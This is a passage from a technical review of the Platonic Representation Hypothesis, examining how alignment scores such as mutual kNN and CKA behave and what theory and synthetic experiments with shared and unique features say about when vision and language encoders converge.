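Scores from galleries of different sizes are easier to compare at equal k/n than at equal k. Shi and colleagues tested galleries of 256 to 16,384 images and found that, at the same k/n, median scores with k = 100 were within 4% of those with k = 10, although scores with k = 1 differed by up to 19%. Researchers disagree about what a falling score at fixed k implies for convergence, but a score is hard to interpret without both k and n.

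### The usual protocol

Most of the encoders in these studies are transformers, which divide an input into tokens, such as patches of an image or pieces of words. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, so researchers have to reduce these to one list per input. For images, Huh and colleagues use the class token, an extra token that gathers information about the whole picture. For captions, they average over all tokens. They found no strong alignment when they used only the caption's last token. Placing the caption in a prompt that asked what the image showed improved the last token's scores, but they were still slightly below those from averaging.

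They then cut off values above the 95th percentile, because a few transformer features take extreme values that could dominate the distances. Next, they scale each item's representation to length 1, which makes cosine similarity and ordinary distance give the same nearest neighbours.

Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks should match, so Huh and colleagues compute a score for every pair of layers and report the highest. A vision model with 12 layers and a language model with 32 have 384 such pairs. The best-matching layers may be far from the networks' final layers, and taking the maximum over many comparisons inflates the reported score.

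These choices can change the conclusions. Shi and colleagues compared BLOOMZ language models with vision models at middle layers and subtracted the chance value from each score. With Huh and colleagues' preparation, mutual kNN tended to rise with language model size (rank correlation 0.84). When Shi and colleagues instead scaled the representations to length 1 without cutting off extreme values, the correlation was −0.92. For CKA, the same change moved the correlation from 0.70 to −1.00.

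### Which scores imply which?

Shi and colleagues order the kinds of agreement by strength, and the table lists them from strongest to weakest. Complete agreement of one kind implies complete agreement of every kind below it, but not of the kinds above it.

| What the two encoders agree on | Score that shows it | Changes that make no difference |
|---|---|---|
| All distances | Largest difference in distance | Rotation |
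| All distances, up to a common factor | CKA | Rotation and uniform scaling |
| All squared distances, up to a factor and an added constant | Pearson correlation of squared distances | The same, and adding a constant to all squared distances |
| The order of all distances | RSA | Any order-preserving change applied to all distances |
| Each item's ranking of the other items | Mutual kNN at every k | A separate order-preserving change for each item |
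| Each item's k nearest neighbours | Mutual kNN at one k | Any change that keeps the neighbour sets |
| The groups formed by linking neighbours | Comparison of the groups | Any change that keeps the groups |

The step from the order of all distances to each item's own ranking is the least obvious. Shi and colleagues illustrate it with four items near the corners of a rectangle 2 units wide and 1 unit high. The top side is 2 units long in both representations, but the bottom side is 2.1 in one and 1.9 in the other. From any corner, the nearest item is at the other end of the short side, followed by the one at the other end of the long side and then the one at the opposite corner. All four rankings are the same in both representations, so mutual kNN is 1 at every k. But the top side is shorter than the bottom side in one representation and longer in the other, so RSA is below 1.

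The same rectangle shows that mutual kNN can differ from another score, the overlap of minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all items. For the rectangle, it consists of the two short sides and the shorter of the two long sides. The encoders differ in which long side is shorter, so their trees differ even though their neighbours agree. In other cases the trees agree while the neighbours differ. Two encoders that put all distances in the same order agree on both scores, but agreement on one score doesn't imply agreement on the other. On real image and text encoders, the difference between the scores is small. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by two encoders' trees joined an item to its nearest neighbour.

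The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is at the top of this ordering, because the idealised encoders in Huh and colleagues' theory agree on all distances. Their main evidence, mutual kNN with k = 10, is near the bottom. This evidence fits the hypothesis, but it also fits encoders that agree on neighbours and little else. In the gallery of 93 topics, two encoders would score 1 even if they placed the topics relative to one another in unrelated ways.

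The ordering holds only for complete agreement, which real encoders never reach. A high but imperfect CKA does not guarantee a high mutual kNN. Suppose 1,000 items form two tight clusters of 500, far apart, and both encoders put the same items in each cluster but independently arrange them at random within it. The distance between the clusters dominates CKA, so CKA is close to 1, but mutual kNN with k = 10 is only about 0.02.

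## Why would unique information limit alignment?

Suppose an image encoder and a text encoder represent the same r features of a scene, such as which objects are in it. Each also represents u features that the other lacks, such as the lighting in a photograph or the writer's tone in a caption. All the features are independent. The shared features have variance 1 in both encoders, and the unique features have variance a.

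For a large number of items, the definition of linear CKA then gives a simple formula. Only the shared features vary together across the encoders, so the squared covariances in the numerator add up to r. Within each encoder, the squared covariances add up to r + ua². The denominator multiplies the square roots of these two equal sums, so

CKA = r / (r + ua²)

With four shared and four unique features, CKA is 0.5 if a = 1, 0.8 if a = 0.5 and 1 if a = 0. The inputs contain the same unique information in all three cases, so it lowers alignment only to the extent that the trained encoders keep it. The variance of the unique features matters more than the number of bits they hold. If every feature takes one of two equally likely values, reducing the variance of the unique features from a = 1 to a = 0.1 raises CKA from 0.5 to 0.99, although each encoder still holds 8 bits of information.

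Encoders without any unique features can still disagree about the shared ones. If shared feature j has variance vⱼ in one encoder and wⱼ in the other, then

CKA = Σ vⱼwⱼ / √(Σ vⱼ² × Σ wⱼ²)

Two encoders that each keep a different half of the shared features have an alignment score of 0. A theory of alignment therefore has to explain why training would drop or shrink unique features and why it would give the shared features the same weights in both encoders. Even explicit alignment does not reliably drop or shrink unique features. *Aligning Multimodal Representations through an Information Bottleneck* (2025) finds that contrastive losses preserve shared content but need not remove the rest. However, *Can multimodal representation learning by alignment preserve modality-specific information?* (2025) proves that an alignment loss can make an encoder lose some of its unique information.

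### Contrastive learning from one-to-one views

In their idealised one-to-one world, Huh and colleagues derive a common kernel for encoders that use contrastive learning within a single modality. Given two observations, an encoder learns to tell whether they occurred close together in time or came from unrelated moments, and its answer depends on the dot product of their representations. The best dot product is, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two observations:

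PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

P(a, b) is the probability that a nearby pair consists of a and b, and P(a)P(b) is what this probability would be if they were unrelated. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the log of the first divided by the second. The log odds that a pair is a nearby one equal the PMI plus an offset. This offset is the same for every a, because swapping a and b changes neither the dot product of their representations nor the PMI. If the world is smooth enough, some encoder can match these log odds exactly. A photograph and its description stand for the same event, so they have the same probabilities, and the image and text encoders end up with the same kernel.

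Huh and colleagues derived one arrangement of colours from how often colours occur together in photographs, and others from language models. All of them roughly matched the arrangement of colours in human perception. However, colour is a favourable case for alignment because people often write about it.

The argument fails when a caption leaves out something that the photograph shows. Suppose red apples, green apples and toffee each make up 10% of observations. Red apples and toffee form 4% of nearby pairs, because fairs sell toffee apples, while green apples and toffee form 1%, the rate expected by chance. In photographs, toffee has a PMI of log 4 = 1.39 with red apples and log 1 = 0 with green ones. If every caption reads "an apple", the two kinds merge into one observation with a probability of 20%, and its PMI with toffee is log(0.05/0.02) = 0.92. The image encoder learns to put red apples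 closer to toffee than green apples are, but the text encoder can't, because the captions don't distinguish them. More training doesn't help, because the co-occurrence probabilities in the photographs differ from those in the captions.

Random variation in wording need not limit alignment. If each event has many possible captions, but every caption identifies its event, and the wordings of two nearby captions are independent, then the probabilities of the wordings appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the PMI and cancel. The kernel is then the same as for the events themselves. But if nearby captions share an author, and the author's style is independent of the events, the PMI between the styles is added to the PMI between the events, and the PMI between photographs has no such term. Whether an encoder keeps unique information can therefore depend on which inputs its objective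 pairs.

Huh and colleagues suggest a limit for such cases that depends on the mutual information between the inputs and on each model's capacity. They do not derive a formula for it, and the example at the start shows that a number of bits alone cannot determine CKA. They leave open how much the limit matters in practice, but point out that CLIP does well on many purely visual tasks even though it is trained to capture only what images and text share.

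The choice of objective can lower CKA even when no information is lost. Shi and colleagues study two contrastive learners trained on the same data in a simplified finite world. The first uses InfoNCE, a standard contrastive loss, and recovers the world's kernel, while the second uses a spectral contrastive loss and learns an exponential of that kernel. A squared distance of D in the first becomes 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)) in the second, where t is the temperature setting. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 4 become 1.26 and 1.96. The distances keep their order, so every item has the same nearest neighbours in both representations, but the CKA between them remains below 1 however much data the learners have.

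### Deep linear networks

A contrastive loss acts directly on the similarities between representations, while many other losses act only on a network's output and constrain its hidden layers much less. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) shows that hidden layers can still align perfectly in a simple model.

Two networks learn to predict the same labels from different versions of the same inputs. Each version represents a modality and is an invertible linear transformation of the original data, so neither contains unique information. Each network multiplies its input by a fixed matrix, then by a series of trainable matrices, then by another fixed matrix. The labels are a linear function of the original data plus random noise.

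The prediction loss determines only the product of the trainable matrices. As in Murphy and Brostow's argument, the next layer can undo an invertible change to a hidden layer's similarity structure, so almost all minimum-loss solutions fail to align with the other network's.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, favours some of these solutions over others. It updates the weights using a small random sample of the data at each step. Earlier work showed that, with a small step size η, this approximately minimises the loss plus η times the average squared gradient for single examples. Among solutions with equal loss, SGD therefore favours the one with the smallest gradients. Making a hidden representation larger increases the gradient of the layer above it and reduces the gradient of the layer below. Ziyin and Chuang prove that the best balance between the two is the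 same for both networks, up to rotation and scaling.

A network with two trainable layers and two independent features shows how this works. Let both features have a variance of 1 in the original data. The network receives feature j multiplied by zⱼ, and must predict vⱼ times the original feature plus noise, with a separate output for each feature. If cⱼ² is the variance of feature j in the hidden layer, the average squared gradient is proportional to

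(z₁² + z₂²)(v₁²/c₁² + v₂²/c₂²) + 2(c₁² + c₂²)

This is smallest when each cⱼ² is proportional to |vⱼ|, the feature's importance for the labels. The input's scaling affects only a factor common to both features, which CKA ignores.

Suppose that both features are equally important, but the first is four times as large as the second in the image version and a quarter as large in the text version. SGD gives the two features equal variances in both networks, so CKA is 1. If weight decay, a penalty on large weights, determines the solution instead, the variance of feature j is |vⱼ|zⱼ. The variances are then in the ratio 4:1 in the image network and 1:4 in the text network, and CKA falls to 8/17 ≈ 0.47, even though the two versions of the data contain the same information.

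Ziyin and Chuang's theorem covers networks of any depth that are wide enough to represent the correct function, and it shows that every layer of one network aligns with every layer of the other. Huh and colleagues proposed that the number of tasks, model capacity and a preference for simple functions cause convergence. These can't explain the alignment in the theorem, because all the competing solutions compute the same function and none of the three causes can favour one solution over another.

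Ziyin and Chuang say six things can break the result, including weight decay. Training with infinitely small steps breaks it because the initial weights then have a permanent effect. Training can also stop at a poor solution, or fail to reach the aligned one because the loss changes too steeply around it. Transforming the labels for one network also breaks alignment, even if the transformation is invertible.

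Unique information, the remaining item on their list, makes representations differ when each network's input has features that the other lacks and the labels depend on them. The two-feature calculation gives the size of this effect in a simple case, where every feature again has its own output. A unique feature that doesn't affect the labels gets a variance of zero, and one that is half as important as the shared features gets half their variance. With four features of each kind, the half-importance case is a = 0.5, where CKA is 0.8. According to Koepke and colleagues' summary, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues also found in synthetic experiments that alignment varies with the balance of shared and unique information.

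Weight decay can also increase alignment. Shi and colleagues studied linear autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their own input. They proved that without weight decay, two runs with infinitely small steps and different random starting weights almost surely end with a CKA below 1, and that weight decay removes the difference between runs on the same data. This is compatible with Ziyin and Chuang's result. Weight decay makes the starting weights irrelevant, but the solution it selects depends on how the input is scaled. This dependence does not reduce alignment when both networks receive identical inputs, as in Shi and colleagues' case.

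The proof assumes that both networks learn the same labels, which is its main weakness as an account of vision and language models. A language model usually predicts the next word, while a vision model such as DINOv2 learns by matching different crops of a photograph. Even transforming the labels can break the alignment, so the theorem explains why the form of the input might not matter when networks share a task, but not why different tasks would lead to the same representation. Extending the theorem to nonlinear networks is also an open problem.

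### A lower bound on alignment error

Balestriero and LeCun need no common labels because their theorem concerns joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). A JEPA learns to give similar representations to two related inputs, known as a positive pair. On its own, this would allow the encoder to represent every input by the same numbers. In the version with the strongest guarantees, whitening prevents this by requiring each of the encoder's k output numbers to have mean 0 and variance 1 and to be uncorrelated with the others. (Here k is the number of outputs, not of neighbours.)

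A simple world has four equally common states: apple, orange, dog and wolf. In a positive pair, each item's partner is the same item half the time, the other item of its kind 30% of the time, and each of the other two items 10% of the time. If an encoder with one output gives the fruit +1 and the animals −1, paired items get different outputs 20% of the time, and no other whitened output keeps paired items as close. Giving apple and dog +1 and orange and wolf −1 would make them differ 40% of the time. If pairs of photographs and pairs of captions both follow these frequencies, the encoder trained on each learns to separate fruit from animals, and the two encoders agree except perhaps for the sign.

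Balestriero and LeCun prove this for any finite world in which each observation identifies its state. A JEPA learns the k best directions in the network of links that its positive pairs create between states. The solution is unique up to rotation if the k-th best direction is strictly better than the next one. If the two tie, encoders can learn different directions. In the example, an encoder with two outputs could use the second to separate apple from orange or dog from wolf, and both are equally good.

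When the two modalities pair different states, the error after the best rotation is at most proportional to the difference between the two sets of pairings, divided by the size of the gap. In 300 randomly generated worlds, the actual error was never more than 18% of this bound, so the bound is very loose.

To include unique content, Balestriero and LeCun let each observation vary in ways that the scene does not determine, such as the wording of a caption or the viewpoint of a photograph. They call this variation nuisance, although it is a nuisance only for alignment. A robot that acts through a camera has to keep track of its viewpoint. If the nuisances in the two modalities are independent, any two whitened encoders f₁ and f₂ satisfy

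min over Q of E‖Qf₁ − f₂‖² ≥ 2k(1 − min ρ)

where Q ranges over all rotations and reflections. The left side is the alignment error, which is 2k for unrelated encoders. The number ρ measures how much of an encoder's representation the scene explains, and the bound uses the lower of the two encoders' values. If C is the covariance matrix of the average representation of each scene, ρ is the trace of the square root of C, divided by k. When each output depends only on the scene or only on nuisance, ρ is simply the share of outputs that depend on the scene.

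The proof uses the fact that, for a given scene, the caption's wording is independent of the photograph's viewpoint. Only the average representation of each scene can therefore covary with the other modality. If an encoder uses four of its eight outputs for wording, ρ is 0.5 and the error is at least 8 out of 16. Whitening gives every output the same variance, so the encoder cannot shrink a unique feature that it keeps. In the CKA formula, a is 1 for every unique feature that the encoder keeps.

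Whether a JEPA encodes nuisance information depends on the positive pairs it is trained on. Two fragments of one caption share its wording as well as its scene. Balestriero and LeCun prove that an encoder trained on such pairs uses some of its outputs to encode wording when some feature of the wording is better preserved across fragments than the k-th best-preserved feature of the scene. Each output used this way adds at least 2 to the minimum error. Separately written captions of the same image share the scene but not the wording, so training on them should avoid this problem. Balestriero and LeCun also argue, without a full proof, that language models keep some of an author's style because they predict the continuation of a text from its beginning, and both parts have the same style.

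To test this, Balestriero and LeCun used images with five human captions each. For each text encoder, they estimated ρ from how much its representations of the five captions differed, and measured its alignment error with DINOv2. They reduced every representation to k = 32 numbers, so unrelated encoders would have an error of 64.

| How the text encoder was trained | ρ | Minimum error | Measured error |
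|---|---|---|---|
| Matching different captions of one image | 0.804 | 12.6 | 33.5 |
| Matching fragments of one caption | 0.655 | 22.1 | 39.4 |
| Predicting the next token | 0.608 | 25.1 | 40.3 |

The encoders that kept more of the wording had larger errors, as the theory predicts. But for the best encoder, the bound accounts for only 38% of the measured error. The rest might come from unique content in DINOv2, whose training compares crops of the same photograph and so favours keeping information about viewpoint and lighting. It might also come from differences in which shared features the two encoders represent. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

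### Why full sharing does not guarantee alignment

By this bound, the error can be zero only if neither representation contains any nuisance, although the inputs may contain plenty. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (Li, 2026) shows that this condition is not sufficient.

Li considers positive pairs in which both members are observations of the same state. In the world of four items, an apple is then always paired with an apple. An encoder that separates fruit from animals gives both members of every pair the same output, and so does one that separates apple and dog from orange and wolf. Both encoders have a training loss of zero and contain no nuisance, so ρ is 1 and the minimum error is 0. But their outputs are uncorrelated, so the actual error is 2, the maximum for encoders with one output. This can happen whenever encoders with k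 outputs are trained on at least 2k + 1 states. With 60 states and 8 outputs, the set of best solutions has 436 dimensions, while the set of rotations of any one solution has only 28.

Li accepts the algebra of the original theorem but questions whether its assumption, that the solution is unique up to rotation, fits the cases the theorem is supposed to explain. Balestriero and LeCun's formal definition allows pairs of different but related states, which can create the gap needed for uniqueness. Their caption experiments, however, pair descriptions of the same image. Real captions can also link different scenes, since "a dog runs on the beach" can describe many photographs. Li's analysis shows that such imperfect views can make an encoder's solution unique up to rotation. But captions and photographs may overlap in different ways, so each encoder could have a unique solution that differs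 from the other's. Li accepts the experiments as evidence that the choice of pairs affects alignment, but not as a test of the theorem.

The conditions that guarantee alignment in Balestriero and LeCun's theorem are therefore much more demanding than shared information alone. The two encoders must also have the same objective, pair the same states with the same frequencies, reach the best solution, and face a problem whose best solution is unique up to rotation. These conditions guarantee that the encoders agree on all distances, but mutual kNN can be perfect under weaker conditions. For example, unique features with a small enough variance may leave every item's nearest neighbours unchanged.

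Part of the objective can even reward content that positive pairs do not share. Balestriero and LeCun's experiments push the distribution of representations towards a Gaussian rather than whitening them exactly. Xu (2026), in *Good Views Are Not Enough*, analyses a world with two scenes, each of which has two possible observations. An encoder that ignores the differences between observations of a scene produces at most two distinct outputs, which fit a Gaussian poorly, and its total loss is above 0.417. An encoder that gives all four observations different outputs has a loss below 0.369, because the better fit outweighs the penalty for differences within pairs, so every optimal encoder keeps some nuisance information about which observation of a scene it received.

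Xu proves a similar result for a world with 513 scenes and 512 outputs, even with exact whitening. If the nuisances in two modalities are independent, the mean squared error per output after the best rotation is above 0.0003. This guaranteed error is tiny, and two of the scenes make up half of all observations, which makes a Gaussian unusually hard to match. With many scenes of similar frequency, an encoder that ignores nuisance could probably match the Gaussian better. The result shows that good pairs don't always remove unique content, but not that the effect is large in practice.

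### Similar predictions, different representations

Identifiability theory studies when data and an objective determine a representation. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) distinguishes representations that are consistent across models from ones that consistently recover the hidden variables that produced the data. Alignment between encoders is evidence that their representations are consistent, but not that they recover those variables.

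Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models that assign a vector f(x) to each input and g(y) to each label or next token. The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), as in many classifiers and language models. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for all inputs and labels, and their vectors are varied enough, an invertible linear map connects their representations. Their CKA can still be below 1, because the map can stretch some directions more than others.

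When the probabilities are only nearly the same, even the linear relation can disappear. Suppose two classifiers both identify cats with almost complete certainty, but one places cats between dogs and horses and the other places them between ships and trucks. These arrangements affect only how each model divides the tiny remaining probability among the wrong labels, so the models make almost identical predictions and can both have nearly perfect loss on the same data. Nielsen and colleagues built pairs of models on this principle and increased the length of the label vectors from 3 to 18. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the correlation between the representations after the best linear maps stayed at about 0.001.

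Something similar can happen in ordinary training. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with two-dimensional representations. The truck cluster lay between cars and ships in one run and between cars and horses in another. The two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the correlation between their representations was only 0.55. These runs are weaker evidence than the constructed pairs, because their output probabilities differed considerably (a divergence of about 1.1) and two dimensions leave little room to arrange ten classes.

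Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance between distributions, based on how the logarithms of the probabilities vary across inputs and labels. This distance takes unlikely labels into account, and a small value guarantees similar representations. Their image classifiers were too far apart for the guarantee to apply. But in a synthetic task with networks 16 to 256 units wide, wider networks were closer by this distance and had more similar representations. Network size may therefore explain some of the similarity between representations, which a low loss alone does not guarantee.

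## What happens when shared and unique information are set by hand?

Nobody knows exactly how much content a real photograph and its caption share. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues therefore made artificial data in which they chose which features the two modalities share, then trained small encoders on each modality separately. The data are simple enough that one can work out what a perfect encoder would do and compare this with the results.

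### The data and the encoders

Every feature is a fair bit, independent of all the others. Let r be the bits that both modalities contain, u₁ the bits that only the first modality contains, and u₂ the bits that only the second contains. The experiment has five steps:

1. The first input is X₁ = [r, u₁].
2. The second input is X₂ = φ([r, u₂]), where φ is a reversible neural network. The number of layers in φ sets the heterogeneity.
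3. Eight of the bits affect the label. U of them come from u₁ and u₂, split as evenly as possible, and the other 8 − U come from r. U ranges from 0 to 8.
4. A one-layer encoder learns to predict the label from X₁ alone. Other encoders, with 1 to 10 layers, learn to predict the same label from X₂ alone.
5. The researchers compute CKA between the layers of the first encoder and those of each second encoder, using 512 items at a time, and keep the highest score.

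They repeated this with five random seeds, and their main results use the highest alignment that any run reached at each U. Their version of CKA includes a correction that brings the average score of unrelated representations close to 0.

The appendix gives 12 features per input, but its formula gives 8 − U shared bits and U unique ones, which add up to 8. *To Align or Not to Align* (Fang, Zhang and Chan, 2025) reuses the dataset to study an added alignment loss, and its description resolves the inconsistency. Each input always has 8 shared bits and 4 unique bits, but some of these have no effect on the label. Each of the eight relevant bits changes the score of each of the four possible labels by a randomly chosen amount, and labels with higher scores are more probable.

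Fang and colleagues report that each dataset has 65,536 samples, or 2¹⁶, the number of possible combinations of 8 shared bits and two sets of 4 unique bits. A single modality has only 2¹² = 4,096 possible inputs, so each occurs about 16 times. Training uses 70% of the samples, so it covers practically every one of these inputs. The test therefore measures how well the encoder has learned the relation between its input and the label, but not whether it can handle new inputs, as encoders of real photographs must.

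### What perfect encoders would do

Tjandrasuwita and colleagues illustrate their task with labels made from only two bits, so these examples can be solved by hand. Here r, u₁ and u₂ are one bit each, and φ is omitted. A perfect encoder outputs the probability that the label is 1, given its own input.

If the label is r, both encoders output r, so the CKA between their outputs is 1. If the label is r OR u₁, the first encoder can output the label itself. The second receives r but not u₁, so it outputs 1 when r is 1 and 0.5 when r is 0. The variances of the two outputs are 3/16 and 1/16, and their covariance is 1/16, so

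CKA = (1/16)² / (3/16 × 1/16) = 1/3

If the label is u₁ OR u₂, each encoder outputs 1 or 0.5 depending on its own unique bit. These bits are independent, so CKA is 0.

| Label | U | Best accuracy from X₁ | Best accuracy from X₂ | CKA of perfect outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| r OR u₁ | 1 | 100% | 75% | 1/3 |
| u₁ OR u₂ | 2 | 75% | 75% | 0 |

The inputs are the same in all three rows, and they always have exactly one bit in common. Only the label changes.

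A similar calculation is possible for eight bits if the label is a number equal to their sum. A perfect encoder adds up the relevant bits in its input and uses the average value for each one it lacks. Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of relevant bits in the two inputs, of which R = 8 − U are shared. The CKA between the outputs is R²/(n₁n₂). If a hidden layer in each encoder instead stores each relevant bit in a separate unit, all with equal variance, the CKA between those layers is R/√(n₁n₂).

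| U | Shared relevant bits | Relevant bits per input | CKA of outputs | CKA of hidden layers | CKA of the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

The last column compares the 12-bit inputs directly, before φ changes the second one. Two encoders that just copied their inputs would get the same score. At U = 8, they would be far more aligned than perfect encoders, because they would keep the eight shared bits that do not affect the label.

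The real task has four labels and random weights, so its scores may not match these numbers. But the calculation implies that alignment should fall steadily as U rises if the encoders learn their task well and discard everything else.

### Alignment falls as U rises

Tjandrasuwita and colleagues found this trend. The table gives the rank correlation between U and the highest alignment, for five depths of φ:

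| Layers in φ | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | −0.950 | −0.833 | −0.983 | −0.983 | −1.000 |

A correlation of −1.000 means that alignment fell at every step from U = 0 to U = 8. With nine values of U, −0.983 means that one neighbouring pair was out of order. Rank correlations don't measure the size of the fall. A drop from 0.9 to 0.8 over the eight steps would give the same −1.000 as a drop from 0.9 to 0.

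The trend does not depend on the choice of score. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues also used a nonlinear version of CKA, mutual kNN, and SVCCA, which compares the main directions of variation in two representations. They computed each score on 256, 512 and 1,024 items, and all 60 correlations were between −0.833 and −1.000. Their mutual kNN used 100 neighbours, a much coarser comparison than the usual ten for real images and captions. Among 256 items, two unrelated encoders would share about 39% of their neighbours by chance. Giving the first encoder two or three layers also made little difference. The researchers explain that one layer is enough for the untransformed input, which makes sense if each label's score is a weighted sum of bits.

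They also measured networks with random, untrained weights. These networks were equally aligned at every U except U = 8. This supports Fang and colleagues' description of the inputs, because if the inputs had contained only 8 − U shared bits, even untrained networks should have become less aligned as U rose. The untrained result also shows that the trend between U = 0 and U = 7 comes from training on the label.

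The exception at U = 8 is puzzling. An untrained network's representations do not depend on the labels, so a change in its alignment must come from the inputs or from how the researchers processed them. Perhaps the inputs in the fully unique dataset have no shared bits, as the formula in the appendix implies for U = 8. The last point of the trend would then not be comparable with the others. The trend would still hold without that point, because alignment also fell fairly consistently over the first eight values, but the strongest contrast in the experiment would partly reflect a different kind of input.

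The calculation for perfect encoders predicts the steady fall, so the result is unsurprising, but it was not guaranteed. The encoders had 12 units per layer, enough to keep all 12 input bits, and the task did not penalise them for keeping irrelevant shared bits. If they had kept all those bits at full strength, alignment would have stayed high at every U. The results suggest that ordinary training on a label makes the relevant features prominent enough to determine the similarity structure. This agrees with Ziyin and Chuang's analysis of linear networks, in which a feature's variance depends on its importance for the labels and irrelevant features disappear.

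### Heterogeneity and encoder depth

Heterogeneity also lowered alignment, but less consistently. The table gives two sets of rank correlations from Tjandrasuwita and colleagues. One is between the highest alignment and the number of layers in φ. The other is between alignment and relative depth, the number of layers in the second encoder minus the number in φ.

| U | Highest alignment and layers in φ | Alignment and relative depth |
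|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.915 | 0.844 |
| 2 | −0.709 | 0.735 |
| 4 | −0.442 | 0.432 |
| 6 | −0.770 | 0.489 |
| 8 | none given | −0.049 |

φ and U affect alignment for different reasons. With U, even perfect encoders give different outputs. φ is reversible, so a perfect encoder would give the same output however many layers φ has, and heterogeneity can lower alignment only if real encoders fail to undo φ completely. The accuracies suggest that they do fail. At U = 0, the encoders of X₂ were right about 86% to 90% of the time when φ had three layers, but only about 80% to 85% of the time when it had nine. A larger encoder or longer training might recover the alignment lost to φ.

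This also explains why depth raises alignment at some levels of U and not at others. A deeper encoder can undo φ better and come closer to the perfect output. At U = 0 the perfect outputs of the two encoders are the same, so getting closer to them raises alignment. At U = 8 the perfect outputs are unrelated, so getting closer to them need not make the encoders more similar. Deeper encoders still predicted the label more accurately at every U. Where alignment did not rise, they did so by using features that the other modality lacks.

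Relative depth rises when the encoder gains a layer and also when φ loses one, so a correlation of 0.844 does not show how much an extra encoder layer helps for a given φ. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues therefore also correlated alignment with encoder depth alone, separately for each φ and seed. The median correlation fell towards zero as U rose, while individual correlations became much more variable and some were negative. On both measures, the benefit of depth fades gradually. At U = 6, the correlation with relative depth is still 0.489, although only two of the eight relevant bits are shared.

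The choice of layers probably explains little of the effect at low U. A deeper encoder has more layers to choose from, so taking the best-matching one could raise its score even if no single layer were better aligned. But this advantage exists at every U, and relative depth made almost no difference at U = 8.

Tjandrasuwita and colleagues conclude that when the modalities differ in information, encoders cannot achieve both perfect alignment and optimal performance. This is correct for the outputs in the OR example. If the label is r OR u₁, the first encoder can match the second only by ignoring u₁, which lowers its best accuracy from 100% to 75%. A hidden layer can be nearly, though not perfectly, aligned without this loss of accuracy, because a unique feature with a small variance hardly lowers CKA. The first encoder could store u₁ in this way, and its later layers could amplify it to predict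 the label perfectly. Whether the conflict matters in practice depends on how strongly training makes the hidden layer represent u₁.

### What else changes with U

U counts the unique bits that affect the label, but as the label u₁ OR u₂ showed, this count doesn't measure unique information. How the bits combine also matters. U is 1 when the label is r OR u₁, and also when the label is 1 only if exactly one of r and u₁ is 1. In the second case, X₂ gives no information about the label, so a perfect encoder of X₂ always outputs 0.5, and CKA is undefined because the output never varies. In the eight-bit task, the random weights can make one shared bit more important than several unique ones, so two datasets with the same U can have different amounts of redundancy. Only averages over many random weights are likely to track U.

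A more serious problem for applying the results to real data is that the two inputs have 8 bits in common whatever U is, at least up to U = 7. Raising U makes the label depend on fewer of those bits, whereas making a caption vaguer reduces what it has in common with the photograph. The experiment is closer to keeping the photograph and caption fixed and changing the question about them, for example from which fruit is in the picture to who owns the garden. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues write that the data impose an upper limit on alignment, but their experiment varies the limit for encoders that specialise in one label. Encoders that keep their whole input would have the same alignment whatever the label was.

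The label also becomes harder to predict. With three layers in φ, the accuracy of the encoders of X₂ fell in steps:

| U | Approximate accuracy | Relevant bits in X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 86–90% | 8 |
| 2 and 3 | 70–74% | 7 |
| 4 and 5 | 68–72% | 6 |
| 6 and 7 | 62–65% | 5 |
| 8 | 58–60% | 4 |

The last column assumes that when U is odd, the extra unique bit goes to the second modality, as Fang and colleagues describe. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues' formula gives it to the first. If that were right, accuracy should have dropped between U = 0 and U = 1, but it did not.

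For an encoder of X₂, the relevant bits that only X₁ contains act as noise in the label. An encoder trained on noisier labels may learn a less orderly representation, which could lower alignment even if the two modalities shared every relevant bit. The design cannot separate this effect from the effect of sharing, because each step in U removes a relevant bit from one encoder's input.

Differences in tuning may also explain some of the change in alignment with U. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues chose the learning rate and weight decay separately for each modality and each level of U, and the theory of linear networks shows that weight decay can affect alignment even when the information stays the same. The checks with other scores do not rule out this explanation, because they measure encoders tuned in the same way.

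Finally, both encoders are trained to predict the same label. At U = 0 they learn the same function of the same bits, so their outputs should agree. Pretrained vision and language models have no such common target, and encoders with different tasks may keep different parts of the shared content. High alignment at U = 0 between encoders with a common task therefore does not show that shared information alone produces alignment.

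Tjandrasuwita and colleagues' results support a narrower claim that when encoders learn the same label from different inputs, their alignment depends on how many of the label's relevant features the inputs share. Extra depth does not make up for missing features. The dependence on shared features holds across scores and depths of φ, and both parts of the claim follow from what perfect encoders would do. In this task, heterogeneity is a practical obstacle for small encoders rather than a limit imposed by the data.

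Fang and colleagues' runs without an alignment loss also use separately trained encoders, but they are not an independent test because the data come from the same design. Balestriero and LeCun's caption encoders provide some evidence without a common label. Those that kept more of a caption's wording were less aligned with DINOv2. But this result concerns unique content that the encoders keep, and it does not show how much an encoder would keep under another objective.

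### A cleaner test

A simple control would keep U at 0, so that the modalities still shared every relevant bit, and randomize some labels until accuracy fell to about 60%, the level the encoders reached at U = 8. If alignment stayed high, label difficulty could not explain the original trend; if it fell, the size of the drop would show how much of the trend to attribute to difficulty.

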